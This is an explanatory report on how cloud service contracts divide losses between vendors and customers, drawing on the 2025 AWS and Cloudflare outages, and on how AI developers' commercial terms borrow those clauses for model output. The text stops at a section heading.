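# Cloud service contracts as a template for dividing liability between AI developers and deployers

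## How does a cloud contract divide losses?

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage or software over the internet instead of owning the machines. The vendor runs large data centres and bills each customer for what it uses, usually by the month. *The Terms They Are A-Changin'* (Bradshaw, Millard and Walden, 2011) compares this change to factories giving up their private generators in the early twentieth century and taking power from the grid. Much of a cloud contract sets out who bears the cost when servers lose their connection, files disappear or intruders get in.

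Companies that sell access to AI models have adopted much of the cloud contract. A developer trains a model and runs it on its own computers or a cloud company's. A deployer is a business that buys access to the model, sends it requests and receives output. The output may be text or code, or an action such as sending an email if the deployer has connected the model to other tools. An AI system that carries out tasks through such actions is called an agent. The agreement between developer and deployer is called a model-access contract. This report explains the cloud clauses first, because whether clauses drafted for servers suit a product whose behaviour neither side can fully predict depends on what those clauses do.

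In both trades the contract binds only the two parties who made it. A shopper whose card details leak from a retailer's cloud database has no contract with the cloud vendor, so nothing the retailer signed can waive her claim against the vendor. The retailer and the vendor can only settle which of them ends up paying. They may do that in advance, through an indemnity, or one of them may pay first and then use a right of recourse to recover some of the money from another party responsible for the harm.

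### Who looks after what

A cloud contract is usually a bundle of documents. A customer agreement holds the main terms, a service-level agreement sets performance targets, and an acceptable use policy lists what the customer must not do. The secretariat of UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade-law commission, wrote a non-binding guide to these contracts for businesses, *Notes on the Main Issues of Cloud Computing Contracts* (2019). According to the guide, customers of standardised services accept all the terms by clicking a button and have little or no room to negotiate.

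The customer agreement of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, is a fairly typical example. The 1 June 2026 version takes effect when the customer clicks to accept it or, without a click, when the customer first uses a service. AWS can amend the agreement by posting a new version on its website, but it promises 90 days' notice before making a service-level agreement worse for customers.

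The clauses on money rest on a division of labour that the industry calls the shared responsibility model, in which the vendor secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it puts there. AWS undertakes to use "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers protect their content, but the customer has to configure the service properly, protect its accounts and keep backups. The vendor is therefore at fault if a thief steals a disk from the data centre, while the customer is at fault if it leaves a database open to the internet without a password.

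How a cloud contract divides losses depends on the type of service. *Cloud Contracting* (Stephens, 2016) describes the three types that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents raw processing and storage and controls the operating system and whatever runs on it. With platform as a service, it controls only the applications it installs. With software as a service, such as web-based email, it controls little beyond a few settings. The less the customer controls, the more the vendor is responsible for, and UNCITRAL expects the vendor of standard office software to be responsible for virtually everything it supplies. Even then, a customer that fails to keep adequate backups may lose its claim when data disappear.

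In practice, responsibility was harder to divide. The AWS terms that Bradshaw and colleagues read in 2010 gave customers "sole responsibility" for security and urged them to encrypt their data. Encryption protects a stored file, but a server normally has to decrypt data before it can process them. The contract therefore left customers bearing a risk that only the vendor could guard against during processing.

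### What the vendor promises

In a service-level agreement (SLA), a provider promises a measurable level of performance and a fixed remedy for missing it. The measure is usually availability, the share of time the service is up. AWS's *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* covers EC2, its service for renting virtual servers. AWS promises "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep EC2 available for at least 99.99% of each month in any region where the customer spreads its servers over two or more separate sites. It calculates availability by subtracting the percentage of minutes the service was unavailable that month from 100%. A 99.99% target allows about four minutes and twenty seconds of downtime in a 30-day month.

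Under this SLA, a region counts as unavailable only when all the customer's servers, across those separate sites, have no outside connection at the same time. A server that answers slowly or wrongly still counts as available. AWS also excludes failures caused by factors beyond its reasonable control, by the customer's own software or by anything the customer did or neglected to do. Exclusions like these can greatly weaken a promise of high availability. Bradshaw and colleagues found that one vendor, ElasticHosts, advertised 100% availability but excluded announced maintenance, attacks by third parties and failures by its own suppliers.

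As UNCITRAL points out, a customer can usually measure a service's performance only at its own end of the connection, so it relies on the vendor's reports for what happened inside the data centre.

When a vendor misses the level, it owes a service credit, which is a discount on the bill. The bands for EC2 are below, with the corresponding downtime in a 30-day month.

| Availability in the month | Downtime | Credit |
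|---|---|---|
| Below 99.99%, down to 99.0% | Over 4.3 minutes, up to 7.2 hours | 10% |
| Below 99.0%, down to 95.0% | Over 7.2 hours, up to 36 hours | 30% |
| Below 95.0% | Over 36 hours | 100% |

The percentages apply only to the month's EC2 bill for the affected region. To receive the credit, the customer must file a claim by the end of the second billing cycle after the incident, with the dates, the times and logs that document the errors. AWS then applies the credit to future bills and owes no refund. The most important sentence for dividing losses comes near the end: "this SLA sets forth your sole and exclusive remedies". Unless the main agreement provides otherwise, a customer whose servers went down can claim only the credit.

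Other cloud providers have terms similar to Amazon's. Bradshaw and colleagues found that every SLA in their survey offered credits instead of refunds, and they noted that a discount on next month's service is worth little to a customer that wants to leave because the service failed so badly.

### What the vendor refuses

Vendors promise very little outside the SLA. A warranty is a contractual promise that a service has a stated quality. The law may also imply warranties that the contract does not state, such as that a product is fit for its purpose, so vendors disclaim them. AWS supplies its services "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they will be uninterrupted, error-free or secure, except where the disclaimer is forbidden by mandatory law, meaning rules that the parties cannot change by contract.

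Cloud contracts also usually exclude each side's liability for consequential loss, meaning loss that follows indirectly from a breach of contract. Each side can then claim only direct damages from the other. If a website crashes, overtime pay for the engineers who restore it looks like a direct loss, while the orders that shoppers would have placed in the meantime look indirect. But the boundary is unclear, and Bloomberg Law's *Contracting in the Cloud* warns that millions of dollars can depend on it after a data breach. Many drafters reduce the uncertainty by naming the losses they want to exclude. AWS lists lost profits, revenue, customers, opportunities and goodwill, as well as the unavailability of the service itself, except for any service credits.

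That exclusion applies equally to both sides, but in effect it favours the vendor. A customer's main loss when a cloud service fails is lost business, whereas a vendor's main loss when a customer defaults is unpaid bills, and AWS keeps its right to payment.

Losses that are not excluded are subject to a liability cap, the most that one party can owe the other. AWS sets the cap at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months for the services that gave rise to the claim. This is close to a market standard. In a cloud survey by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2019), 87% of respondents agreed that caps tend to equal the preceding twelve months' fees, with higher caps for data-security incidents (two to five times as much, or a fixed sum of $1 million to $10 million). In the same survey, 85% said that contracts generally exclude consequential damages. Stephens describes "a sort of uneasy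 truce" between the two sides' lawyers at 100% to 125% of the previous year's charges.

Liability caps used to be tighter. The vendors that Bradshaw and colleagues studied in 2010 typically capped their liability at what the customer had paid in a single month, which made the cap zero for free services. The comparison is rough because the 2010 figure comes from standard terms offered online, while respondents to a law firm's survey probably also had negotiated contracts in mind.

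Courts have held customers to these clauses. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying Defendant's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2018), a US federal court applied a subscription agreement's liability cap of one year's fees to all the customer's claims except fraud, which it left undecided because the facts were in dispute.

### An invented example

A hypothetical retailer runs its online shop on a cloud service for $20,000 a month. The vendor promises 99.9% availability. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the vendor can be down for 0.1% of them, or 43.2 minutes, without breaking its promise.

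One day the service fails for six hours, or 0.83% of the month, which reduces availability to 99.17%. The contract provides a 10% credit for availability between 99.0% and 99.9%. These terms are realistic, since AWS uses the same level and credit for its Compute Optimizer service. The retailer has lost $300,000 of sales and receives $2,000 off a later bill.

If the credit is the sole remedy, the retailer recovers only two-thirds of a cent for each dollar of lost sales. Without the sole-remedy clause, the retailer could sue for damages, but the exclusion of lost profits and revenue would bar it from recovering any of the $300,000 in missed sales. It might still recover the overtime it paid its engineers.

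The cap would matter only if the exclusion also did not apply. It would then limit recovery to twelve months' fees, which at $20,000 a month come to $240,000, or $60,000 less than the lost sales. A customer four months into its contract would have paid only $80,000 and could recover no more than that.

Lost sales overstate the damage, since the retailer still has the goods it did not ship. With a 30% profit margin, its real loss would be closer to $90,000, well below the annual cap. So the cap may never matter in an ordinary outage. Nearly all of the limit on what the retailer can recover comes from the sole-remedy clause and the exclusion of lost profits.

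### When an outsider claims

The retailer's outage hurt only the retailer. Cloud contracts handle claims by outsiders with indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's loss. The vendor's and customer's indemnities differ greatly in scope.

If a third party sues a customer claiming that an AWS service infringes a patent or copyright, AWS will defend the case and pay the final judgment or settlement. It does not cover infringement that arises from combining its service with another product, and it may respond to the claim by withdrawing the service. In return, the customer indemnifies AWS against third-party claims over the customer's use of the services, its breaches of the law and its disputes with its own users. If the invented retailer's shop defames a supplier, and the supplier sues both the retailer and the cloud company, the retailer pays both companies' costs.

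The exclusion and the cap do not apply to payments under these indemnities. A customer may therefore owe its vendor an unlimited sum, even though the vendor can owe the customer no more than $240,000 for a breach. Parties who negotiate their contracts often raise the limits on the vendor's liability too. According to UNCITRAL, they commonly agree on higher or unlimited liability where one side's fault exposes the other to claims or fines over personal data or intellectual property.

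### Which law, which court, which country

A governing-law clause picks the law that decides a dispute, and a forum clause picks the court or arbitrator that hears it. The two appear together because, as UNCITRAL explains, the chosen court applies its own country's rules to decide whether the choice of law is valid. Vendors of standardised services generally name their home law and home courts. AWS, based in Seattle, uses Washington State law in terms on its contracting-party site. Bradshaw and colleagues examined 31 sets of terms offered to customers in Britain and the European Union. Fifteen specified the law of a US state, most often California, and eight specified English law, either generally or for British and European customers.

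If a small customer has to sue on another continent, the dispute can end before anyone argues about liability caps, because few retailers will sue that far away over a sum the contract has already reduced.

Data residency is a promise to store or process data in a named country or region. UNCITRAL warns that without such a promise, a vendor will most likely move data between locations, because backups and round-the-clock support usually depend on having several. Standard terms on data residency have improved. In 2010 AWS asked customers to pick a region when they signed up, but Bradshaw and colleagues found no clause warranting that the data would stay there, and had to argue that the customer's choice formed part of the contract. In its current agreement, AWS promises not to move content out of the selected regions except as necessary to comply with the law or a binding government order.

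Neither type of clause can override mandatory law. A country's data-protection statute may apply merely because people there can access the service, whatever law the parties have chosen. If a statute requires certain records to stay in the country, a contract cannot permit their transfer abroad.

### Where the terms came from, and who could change them

Many of the provisions in cloud contracts go back to the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute that US states use for sales of goods. The code does not apply to cloud services, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014) explains, but software lawyers had long borrowed its language, and cloud lawyers did the same. Bradshaw and colleagues identify two other influences. Many vendors had begun in web hosting, where companies kept their distance from customers and used broad disclaimers. Many were also American, and US legal culture is more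 relaxed about such disclaimers than Europe's. Salesforce, which had a record of long customer relationships, accepted noticeably more liability than most vendors.

That evidence comes from the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London, which Microsoft funded but which worked independently. Its researchers read the 31 sets of terms, from 27 vendors, in January 2010 and checked them again that summer. Most vendors, including all the American ones, firmly excluded liability for damage arising from use of their services. Many claimed the right to amend the contract by posting a new version online, and only about half the documents carried a revision date. The sample covered only terms for immediate online sign-up, so it could not show what a large customer might be able to negotiate.

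*Negotiating Cloud Contracts*, the project's next study, published in 2012, addressed that question through interviews with vendors, customers, law firms and others in the market about requests to change standard terms. Liability came up most, ahead of service levels, data protection and security, exit rights, the vendor's power to alter the service, and intellectual property. Governments and financial institutions were asking for better terms, and niche vendors and new entrants were agreeing to them, but smaller firms often lacked the bargaining power to get them. Vendors complained that customers wanted the cheapest service with the strongest assurances. Ian Walden, one of the researchers, warned that forcing more liability on vendors while keeping prices low might hold back the market.

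Queen Mary's 2012 headline announcing the study, *Days of 'one-size-fits-all' cloud contracts are numbered, report finds*, proved right only for customers with enough bargaining power to negotiate. By 2016, Stephens was reporting that these customers could strike out the exclusion of lost profits and obtain unlimited liability for data breaches. *Dear Cloud, I Think We Have Trust Issues* (Lynn, 2021) found that the overwhelming majority of cloud customers still clicked to accept standard terms with no opportunity to negotiate.

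The standard terms did change. By 2021 *Contracts for Clouds, Revisited*, by Michels, Millard and Turton, had compared the terms of 40 services with the project's findings from 2010, 2013 and 2015. It found that vendors had begun to write separate terms for American and European customers, and for businesses and consumers, and that their contracts had moved closer to European consumer law. Most of that protection applies to consumers. A business that signs up with AWS today still accepts the exclusion of lost profits and the twelve-month cap, unless it is big enough to negotiate.

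## Why did that division work for the cloud?

Most customers that negotiate their contracts still accept a liability cap, so caps don't survive only because small customers cannot negotiate. In 2022 Legal Evolution, a website about the legal industry, published figures on 289 negotiated contracts for low-risk IT services under US law. More than half of customers' own standard forms specified unlimited liability, yet almost 93% of the negotiated contracts contained a cap, most often at twelve months' fees. More than 94% limited the types of damages the customer could claim. The vendors may have bargained harder, but a customer can also have good reasons to accept a cap.

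### The trouble with full liability

A cloud vendor's customers share its data centres and software, so one fault can hurt thousands of them at once. Suppose a vendor has 20 customers like the invented retailer, each paying $240,000 a year, and an outage costs each of them $5 million. Full compensation would come to $100 million, more than twenty years of the vendor's revenue from those customers. The vendor would probably go bankrupt before paying it. A cap of twelve months' fees would limit the total to $4.8 million.

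The vendor also cannot see how much each customer stands to lose. Two customers may rent identical servers at the same price, one to run its checkout and the other to store old payroll files. To compensate both in full, the vendor would have to study each customer's business and set a separate price for each. Otherwise it would have to charge everyone for the average risk, and the customer storing payroll files would subsidise the one running a checkout.

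Customers know better than their provider what they stand to lose in an outage, and they can limit the loss by keeping backups, running a copy of their systems in another region or signing up with a second supplier. In Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* (2025), Aimee Cardwell, a former security chief at UnitedHealth Group, said that an outage of more than 12 hours would justify switching to a backup system, but that she did not know whether a four-hour one would. A customer that could recover every lost sale from its vendor would have little reason to work out when switching is worthwhile, or to pay for the backup.

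### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed a general version of this argument. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) look for the rules that minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. For accidents and pollution, this suggests placing the cost on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, which lawyers call the cheapest cost avoider.

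Often nobody knows which party can avoid a harm at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Melamed would then put the cost of the harm on whoever can most easily use the market to get the right party to act. If it is unclear whether an activity's benefits justify its costs, they would put the cost on the party best able to judge.

The vendor and the customer can each be the cheapest cost avoider for part of the loss from an outage. Only the vendor can fix faulty software in its data centre, so it is the cheapest avoider of the outage itself. The customer can often avoid the resulting lost sales more cheaply, because it knows which of its systems need a backup. A contract that gives the customer a small credit for the outage but excludes liability for lost profits roughly matches this split.

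The match is rough because many customers may each pay for a precaution that one repair by the vendor would make unnecessary. If a $400,000 repair would spare 20 customers from spending $100,000 each on backups, the vendor should pay for it, since the backups would cost $2 million in total. The vendor may not do so if its liability is capped.

### Could the two sides bargain their way to the right answer?

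The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining were free, it would not matter for efficiency which party the law first made liable. He imagines a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land, where adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops. If the law makes the rancher liable, the steer costs him $3 in compensation. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give up the steer, and he loses that money if he keeps it. In both cases the rancher keeps the steer only if it earns him more than $3, so the law changes who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

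By the same reasoning, a liability cap would not reduce safety if bargaining were free, because customers would pay the vendor for any precaution worth more to them than it cost.

Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic". People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When this costs more than the bargain would gain them, the parties keep the initial legal position. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, stresses that Coase did not consider the result about costless bargaining his article's central insight, and used negotiation mainly as a convenient fiction for criticising earlier economists.

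Bargaining is costly, for example, for cloud customers who click to accept standard terms. The vendor's terms work much like Coase's initial legal position, so the loss will probably stay where the document puts it. Customers who want a safer data centre also face freeloaders, since a better backup generator protects those who did not contribute to it. Calabresi and Melamed count the cost of excluding freeloaders among the costs of negotiation.

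### Contracts with gaps

Even well-advised companies with plenty of time cannot write a contract that covers everything that might go wrong. Economists call a contract that leaves some situations open an incomplete contract. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine, with a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. The contract does not rule out high-ash coal, which is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn. The mine can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because bringing coal from elsewhere would cost the plant too much.

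The mine's owner has what Hart calls residual control rights, the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. The plant could protect itself by buying the mine or by locating equally far from several mines.

A cloud vendor has the same kind of control over its maintenance, updates and network design. A customer can run its own servers, which is like buying the mine, or design its systems to work with several vendors, which is like staying near several mines. Both are expensive, and many customers prefer to rent from one vendor and accept the gaps.

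Service-level agreements deal with some of those gaps by measuring results. A contract that counts the minutes a server was down doesn't have to list all the ways it can fail. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* gives this approach some theoretical support. It argues that trouble describing physical events in advance need not limit the payoffs a contract can achieve, as long as the parties do not renegotiate. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, found that the freedom to rescind a contract and negotiate a new one severely limits the revisions the parties can build into the original. But customers on standard cloud terms rarely get to renegotiate.

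### What a cap does to the incentive to take care

Suppose a vendor has one customer, which would lose $5 million in a serious failure. The chance of such a failure is 20% a year, and the vendor can reduce it to 5% by buying a precaution for $400,000 a year. The customer's expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) then falls from $1 million to $250,000 a year. The precaution is well worth buying because it saves $750,000 a year for $400,000.

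If a cap limits its liability to $240,000, however, spending $400,000 reduces the vendor's expected payment by only $36,000, from $48,000 to $12,000.

With 20 such customers, all protected by the same precaution, the calculation changes:

| Expected yearly cost | Without the precaution | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's loss | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| Vendor's capped payment to one customer | $48,000 | $12,000 | $36,000 |
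| Vendor's capped payments to 20 customers | $960,000 | $240,000 | $720,000 |

The vendor now saves $720,000 and should buy the precaution. Twelve customers would be enough to make it worthwhile. Caps therefore do less damage in a standardised business, where one repair protects every customer, than in one where each customer needs separate protection.

Serving many customers does not fully restore the vendor's incentive to take the precaution. The 20 customers together gain $15 million from it, while the vendor gains $720,000. If the precaution cost $2 million, the customers would still gain far more than that, but liability would give the vendor no reason to pay for it.

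The example also overstates the vendor's incentive under the cap, because after an ordinary outage the vendor owes only a service credit. Suppose the credit is a full month's bill, or $20,000. The precaution then saves the vendor $3,000 per customer, so the vendor needs 134 customers to justify the expense. A large cloud company has many more than that, but a small one may not. The example also leaves out the risk of losing customers who are fed up with outages, which may well be a stronger incentive for both companies than the credit.

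### The AWS outage of October 2025

Two large outages in the autumn of 2025 tested these ideas. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the first to the system that maintained DNS records for DynamoDB, an AWS database. DNS turns names into numerical addresses. Two copies of an updating program were running at once. One was running late and wrote an old set of addresses over a new one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database's entry for the Northern Virginia region empty. The automation could not repair this, so engineers had to do it.

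The database was back in just under three hours, but by then the failure had disrupted the system for starting new virtual servers. The whole incident lasted about fourteen and a half hours, from late on 19 October to the following afternoon.

Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) put US companies' losses at $500 million to $650 million. Parametrix sells outage insurance, so it has an interest in high estimates. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated that insured losses were between $38 million and $581 million, probably towards the lower end, and that the outage affected nearly 70,000 organisations. Dividing even Parametrix's highest figure among them gives less than $10,000 each. This average is crude because the two companies counted different things, but it suggests that many customers lost little while some lost a lot.

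Parametrix found that the damage depended on when a company was busiest and how much it relied on starting extra servers to meet demand. Transport, trading and logistics companies suffered most because the longer second phase coincided with their morning peak. A vendor would have struggled to price those differences in advance.

Customers' own precautions partly protected them. According to AWS, customers who kept copies of their database tables in other regions could still use those copies. But many of AWS's "global" services depend on Northern Virginia, and Parametrix reported disruption even among companies that had spread their systems across regions. Customers worldwide of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, temporarily lost one way of logging in.

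AWS's account gives no figure for credits. Three days after the outage, CyberCube predicted that AWS would reimburse companies, partly to avoid lawsuits. If all fourteen and a half hours counted as downtime under the service-level agreement for EC2, AWS's virtual servers, availability for October would be about 98%, and a customer with a $20,000 EC2 bill in the region could claim a $6,000 credit. But much of the outage might not count. The agreement counts lost connections, and AWS says that servers already running stayed healthy, so a customer that only could not start new servers might receive nothing.

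### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025, many of its customers' sites showed visitors an error page. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, blames a change to database permissions that caused a query to return duplicate rows. The duplicates doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's software uses to detect bots. The file then exceeded a limit in the software, which crashed. The main disruption lasted about three hours, and everything was working again after just under six.

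Customers had trouble protecting themselves this time. Most users could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard because the login page depended on another Cloudflare service that had failed, so some customers may have been unable to use the dashboard to route their traffic around the problem. *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (Krebs on Security, 2025) includes advice to use more than one DNS supplier and to divide applications so that one vendor's failure does not spread, but customers had to arrange that before the outage.

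Prince gives no estimate of customers' losses or of the credits Cloudflare owed. Cloudflare's terms for large customers promise 100% uptime, with credits as the sole remedy. *When the Cloud goes down* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) applies these terms to a hypothetical customer that pays $25,000 a month and loses $100,000 an hour for six hours. Even with a premium support plan that multiplies the credit by 25, the customer receives about $5,200, less than 1% of its $600,000 loss.

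### Did customers get a fair deal?

Yuskeselieva, a technology lawyer, concludes that customers almost always bear the economic risk of an outage. She says the clauses reinforce one another, and that repeated failures often do not amount to the material breach that would let a customer leave. Cloudflare (2025) reported another outage, of about 25 minutes, on 5 December, less than three weeks after its larger outage. Because big vendors rarely agree to pay damages, Yuskeselieva advises customers to negotiate for a right to terminate after repeated failures and for help with moving off the service. Smaller customers may not be able to get even these terms.

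The reply is that low prices already compensate customers. In the invented example, after the vendor has bought the precaution, each customer still has a 5% chance each year of losing $5 million, an expected annual loss of $250,000. A vendor liable for all of it would have to more than double its $240,000 annual charge. Some customers might gladly pay that, but the one with the payroll archive would be buying protection it did not need. That customer is better off with the cheap service, and the one running the checkout can spend its savings on backups or insurance.

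This is a good argument for having some cap, and the negotiated contracts are consistent with it. But the figures from those contracts do not include prices, so we cannot tell from them how big a discount customers get for giving up their claims. Customers who have never read the clause also cannot weigh it against a discount. The argument is even weaker as a defence of credits worth 1% of the loss, especially where the vendor could have prevented the failure cheaply.

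### Five conditions

The cloud's division of losses worked because five conditions mostly held. An AI contract that borrows cloud clauses needs the same conditions or substitutes for them.

1. A breach can be measured. Minutes of downtime are easy to define and count, even if customers have to rely on the vendor for some of the data. Wrong answers are harder. During the November outage, customers on Cloudflare's older software saw no errors, but the software gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots also turned away real people. A measure of availability could miss that completely.

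2. The cause can be traced. Contracts that excuse the vendor for the customer's mistakes need a way to tell whose mistake it was. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, but they found the faulty file within hours and Prince published the database query behind it.

3. The party that pays controls the risk. Vendors can repair their data centres, and customers can decide how much backup to buy. This condition held less well when customers could not log in to change their settings, or when their backup region depended on the one that had failed.

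4. Losses can be bounded. An outage ends, and a retailer can estimate what each hour will cost. It is harder to put a limit on the cost of leaked data. Almost a third of the negotiated contracts in Legal Evolution's figures had a second, usually higher cap for particular claims, and data was among the most common subjects.

5. Few outsiders are hurt. When a shop goes offline, its customers can usually wait or buy elsewhere, and most of the loss stays with the business that accepted the cloud terms. There are exceptions. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike halted air travel in 2024, and while Delta Air Lines could sue CrowdStrike under a contract, its stranded passengers had never signed one.

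## What do AI model contracts promise and refuse?

A deployer's contract with an AI developer looks much like the one it already has for its servers. The deployer accepts standard terms with a click, pays for what it uses and agrees that neither side will usually owe the other more than twelve months' fees. Unlike a rented server, which stores and processes what the customer puts on it, a model generates new output that may be false. Developers have dealt with this mainly by promising nothing about the output's accuracy.

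OpenAI's Services Agreement and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are the standard business contracts of two leading developers. Consumers accept separate terms. OpenAI's main clauses have hardly changed in three years. Its May 2025 agreement kept the warranty and the liability cap from OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which seem to date from November 2023, and both clauses are also in the version for US federal agencies that the government approved on 30 April 2026. OpenAI revised the general agreement with effect from 1 January 2026, but the cap is still twelve months' fees, according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms.

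### A promise about the documentation

OpenAI warrants that its services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation", meaning the documents it publishes or gives to deployers. Suppose the invented retailer now spends $20,000 a month on a model that answers shoppers' questions. According to the documentation, the model can return order numbers in a fixed format, but an update breaks that feature and refunds stop for a day. OpenAI has probably broken its warranty, and the retailer can claim its engineers' overtime, though not its lost profits.

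Anthropic warrants only that it has authority to sign the contract and that signing does not break its corporate rules. It supplies the services and outputs "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate, complete or error-free. The retailer would have no warranty claim for the broken feature.

Suppose the model tells shoppers they have 90 days to return goods when the shop allows 30, and the retailer loses $50,000 by honouring that answer. The retailer would probably have no warranty claim against either developer, because OpenAI also declines to promise that it will correct defects, that the service will meet the deployer's needs or that output will be accurate. OpenAI's warranty covers ordinary software faults but not the mistakes particular to language models.

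OpenAI also controls how much the warranty covers, since it writes the documentation. The definition of "Documentation" sets no date, so the company can presumably narrow its promise by editing a web page. But the definition includes anything of the kind that OpenAI makes public. A deployer might argue that this includes a published report on how often a model makes mistakes, although the disclaimer of accuracy would count against that argument.

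A salesperson's assurances are unlikely to help a deployer, because OpenAI's agreement replaces all earlier communications between the two sides, written or oral. A deployer persuaded by an impressive demonstration therefore needs to get the promised performance written into its order form. A signed order form takes priority over OpenAI's standard terms, so a deployer with enough bargaining power can use it to obtain better ones.

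### Who answers for the output?

OpenAI's agreement makes the deployer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate and suitable. Anthropic likewise leaves the deployer to decide whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. Anthropic also requires the deployer to warn its own users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them, so the retailer would have to tell shoppers to check what its assistant says about returns.

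OpenAI and Anthropic reach this result partly by defining "Customer Content" as both the deployer's inputs and the model's outputs. Cloud contracts make customers responsible for their content, which usually means files they created or collected. Under the AI developers' definition, that responsibility also covers material the developer's own product generated. OpenAI then disclaims all liability for customer content.

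Both companies also give the deployer ownership of the output. This benefits a business that wants to publish or sell what the model writes, but ownership has no value when the output is wrong.

There is a good argument for making the deployer responsible. The developer cannot tell whether a generated paragraph will go into a birthday card or a letter refusing a loan, but the deployer knows and can pay someone to check the loan letters. For the same reason, cloud customers are left to decide which of their systems need a backup.

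But only the developer can retrain the model. If a model regularly misreads one kind of invoice, it may cost far less for the developer to fix the model once than for every deployer to check its output, as with repairs to a shared data centre. Under these clauses, the developer has no direct reason to pay for that fix, apart from wanting to keep its customers.

Developers add further warnings for risky fields. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which supplement the main agreement, require users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify its information and not to rely "primarily or solely" on it when deciding about a patient. They also state that OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, so a hospital might reasonably be unsure what it can use the healthcare product for. For its financial products, OpenAI describes the output as informational and leaves responsibility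 for decisions with the user.

OpenAI promises even less for features it labels as beta or preview. It offers them "as-is", excludes them from its indemnities and, in the main agreement, accepts no liability for them. A deployer that builds on one of these features also gives up the documentation warranty.

### The cap and its exceptions

The table compares the two contracts with the customer agreement of AWS, which sells access to AI models as well as servers.

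| | AWS | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty of the service | None ("as is") | Matches its documentation | None ("as is") |
| Buyer's responsibility for content | Protect and back up its own content | Check output and answer for its use | Judge whether output is suitable and warn users |
| Liability cap | Twelve months' fees for the services concerned | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees |
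| Outside the cap | Indemnities, unpaid bills | Indemnities, unpaid bills, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities |
| Notice of new terms | Posting online, or 90 days if a service-level agreement gets worse | 30 days if OpenAI considers the change material | 30 days |

The caps are almost identical, but their exceptions differ. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence (carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake) and wilful misconduct. Anthropic lifts its cap only for the indemnities. It applies its limits to negligence and strict product liability "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law", so a deployer with evidence of gross negligence would have to rely on the law to override them.

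Both contracts also exclude consequential loss, but OpenAI's has a separate list of exceptions to that exclusion, including breaches of confidentiality and of OpenAI's own security commitments. If thieves steal the retailer's chat records because OpenAI broke those commitments, the retailer can claim lost profits as well as direct losses. The cap still applies, so the retailer recovers at most $240,000 unless OpenAI was grossly negligent. Anthropic's contract excludes lost profits even after such a breach. Neither standard contract has the higher cap for security incidents that Baker McKenzie's respondents described as usual in cloud contracts.

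As in cloud contracts, a liability cap based on fees lets new customers recover the least, and under Anthropic's Commercial Terms the cap is zero for a business that has paid nothing. The $100 minimum that some articles mention comes from Anthropic's consumer terms, not its Commercial Terms.

In practice, few claims over bad output would reach the liability cap. In the cloud example, the sole-remedy clause and the exclusion of lost profits did the most to limit what the customer could recover. A deployer's claim over a wrong answer from a model fails earlier, because the developer never promised a correct one. Raising the cap to ten years' fees would not help the retailer with its 90-day returns, because the retailer would first need a promise from the developer that covered wrong answers.

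In the version of its contract for US federal agencies, OpenAI dropped the customer's indemnity and added exceptions to the liability cap for fraud and for death or injury caused by its negligence. The parties attribute these changes to procurement law, so the changes are weak evidence of what another large buyer could negotiate. OpenAI still kept the twelve-month cap, the disclaimer of accuracy and the clause making the customer solely responsible for using the output.

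### Changing the terms and the model

Anthropic can change its Commercial Terms by posting an update, which takes effect 30 days later and does not apply retroactively. Changes made in response to new laws take effect immediately. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of changes it decides "in its sole judgment" are material, except for changes made to comply with the law. Other changes apply as soon as it posts them, and a deployer accepts them by continuing to use the service. Later changes mostly don't affect an order form signed by both sides, but the new terms still apply to features launched after signing. Federal agencies get firmer protection because both sides must sign any material change to their agreement.

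A deployer may care more about changes to the model than about changes to the contract. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI must notify the deployer, which then has five business days to give 30 days' notice that it is leaving. This clause suits the loss of a feature better than a decline in the quality of the model's answers. If every feature still worked but the model became worse at answering questions about returns, the retailer could easily need more than five business days to notice.

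Anthropic can also suspend a deployer's access for several reasons, including when the service is attacked, when it suspects a breach of its usage rules, or when serving the deployer would cause "a material increase in the cost". It accepts no liability for losses from a suspension, so a retailer whose assistant goes offline because of cost has no claim, even if the retailer did nothing wrong.

### How typical are these contracts?

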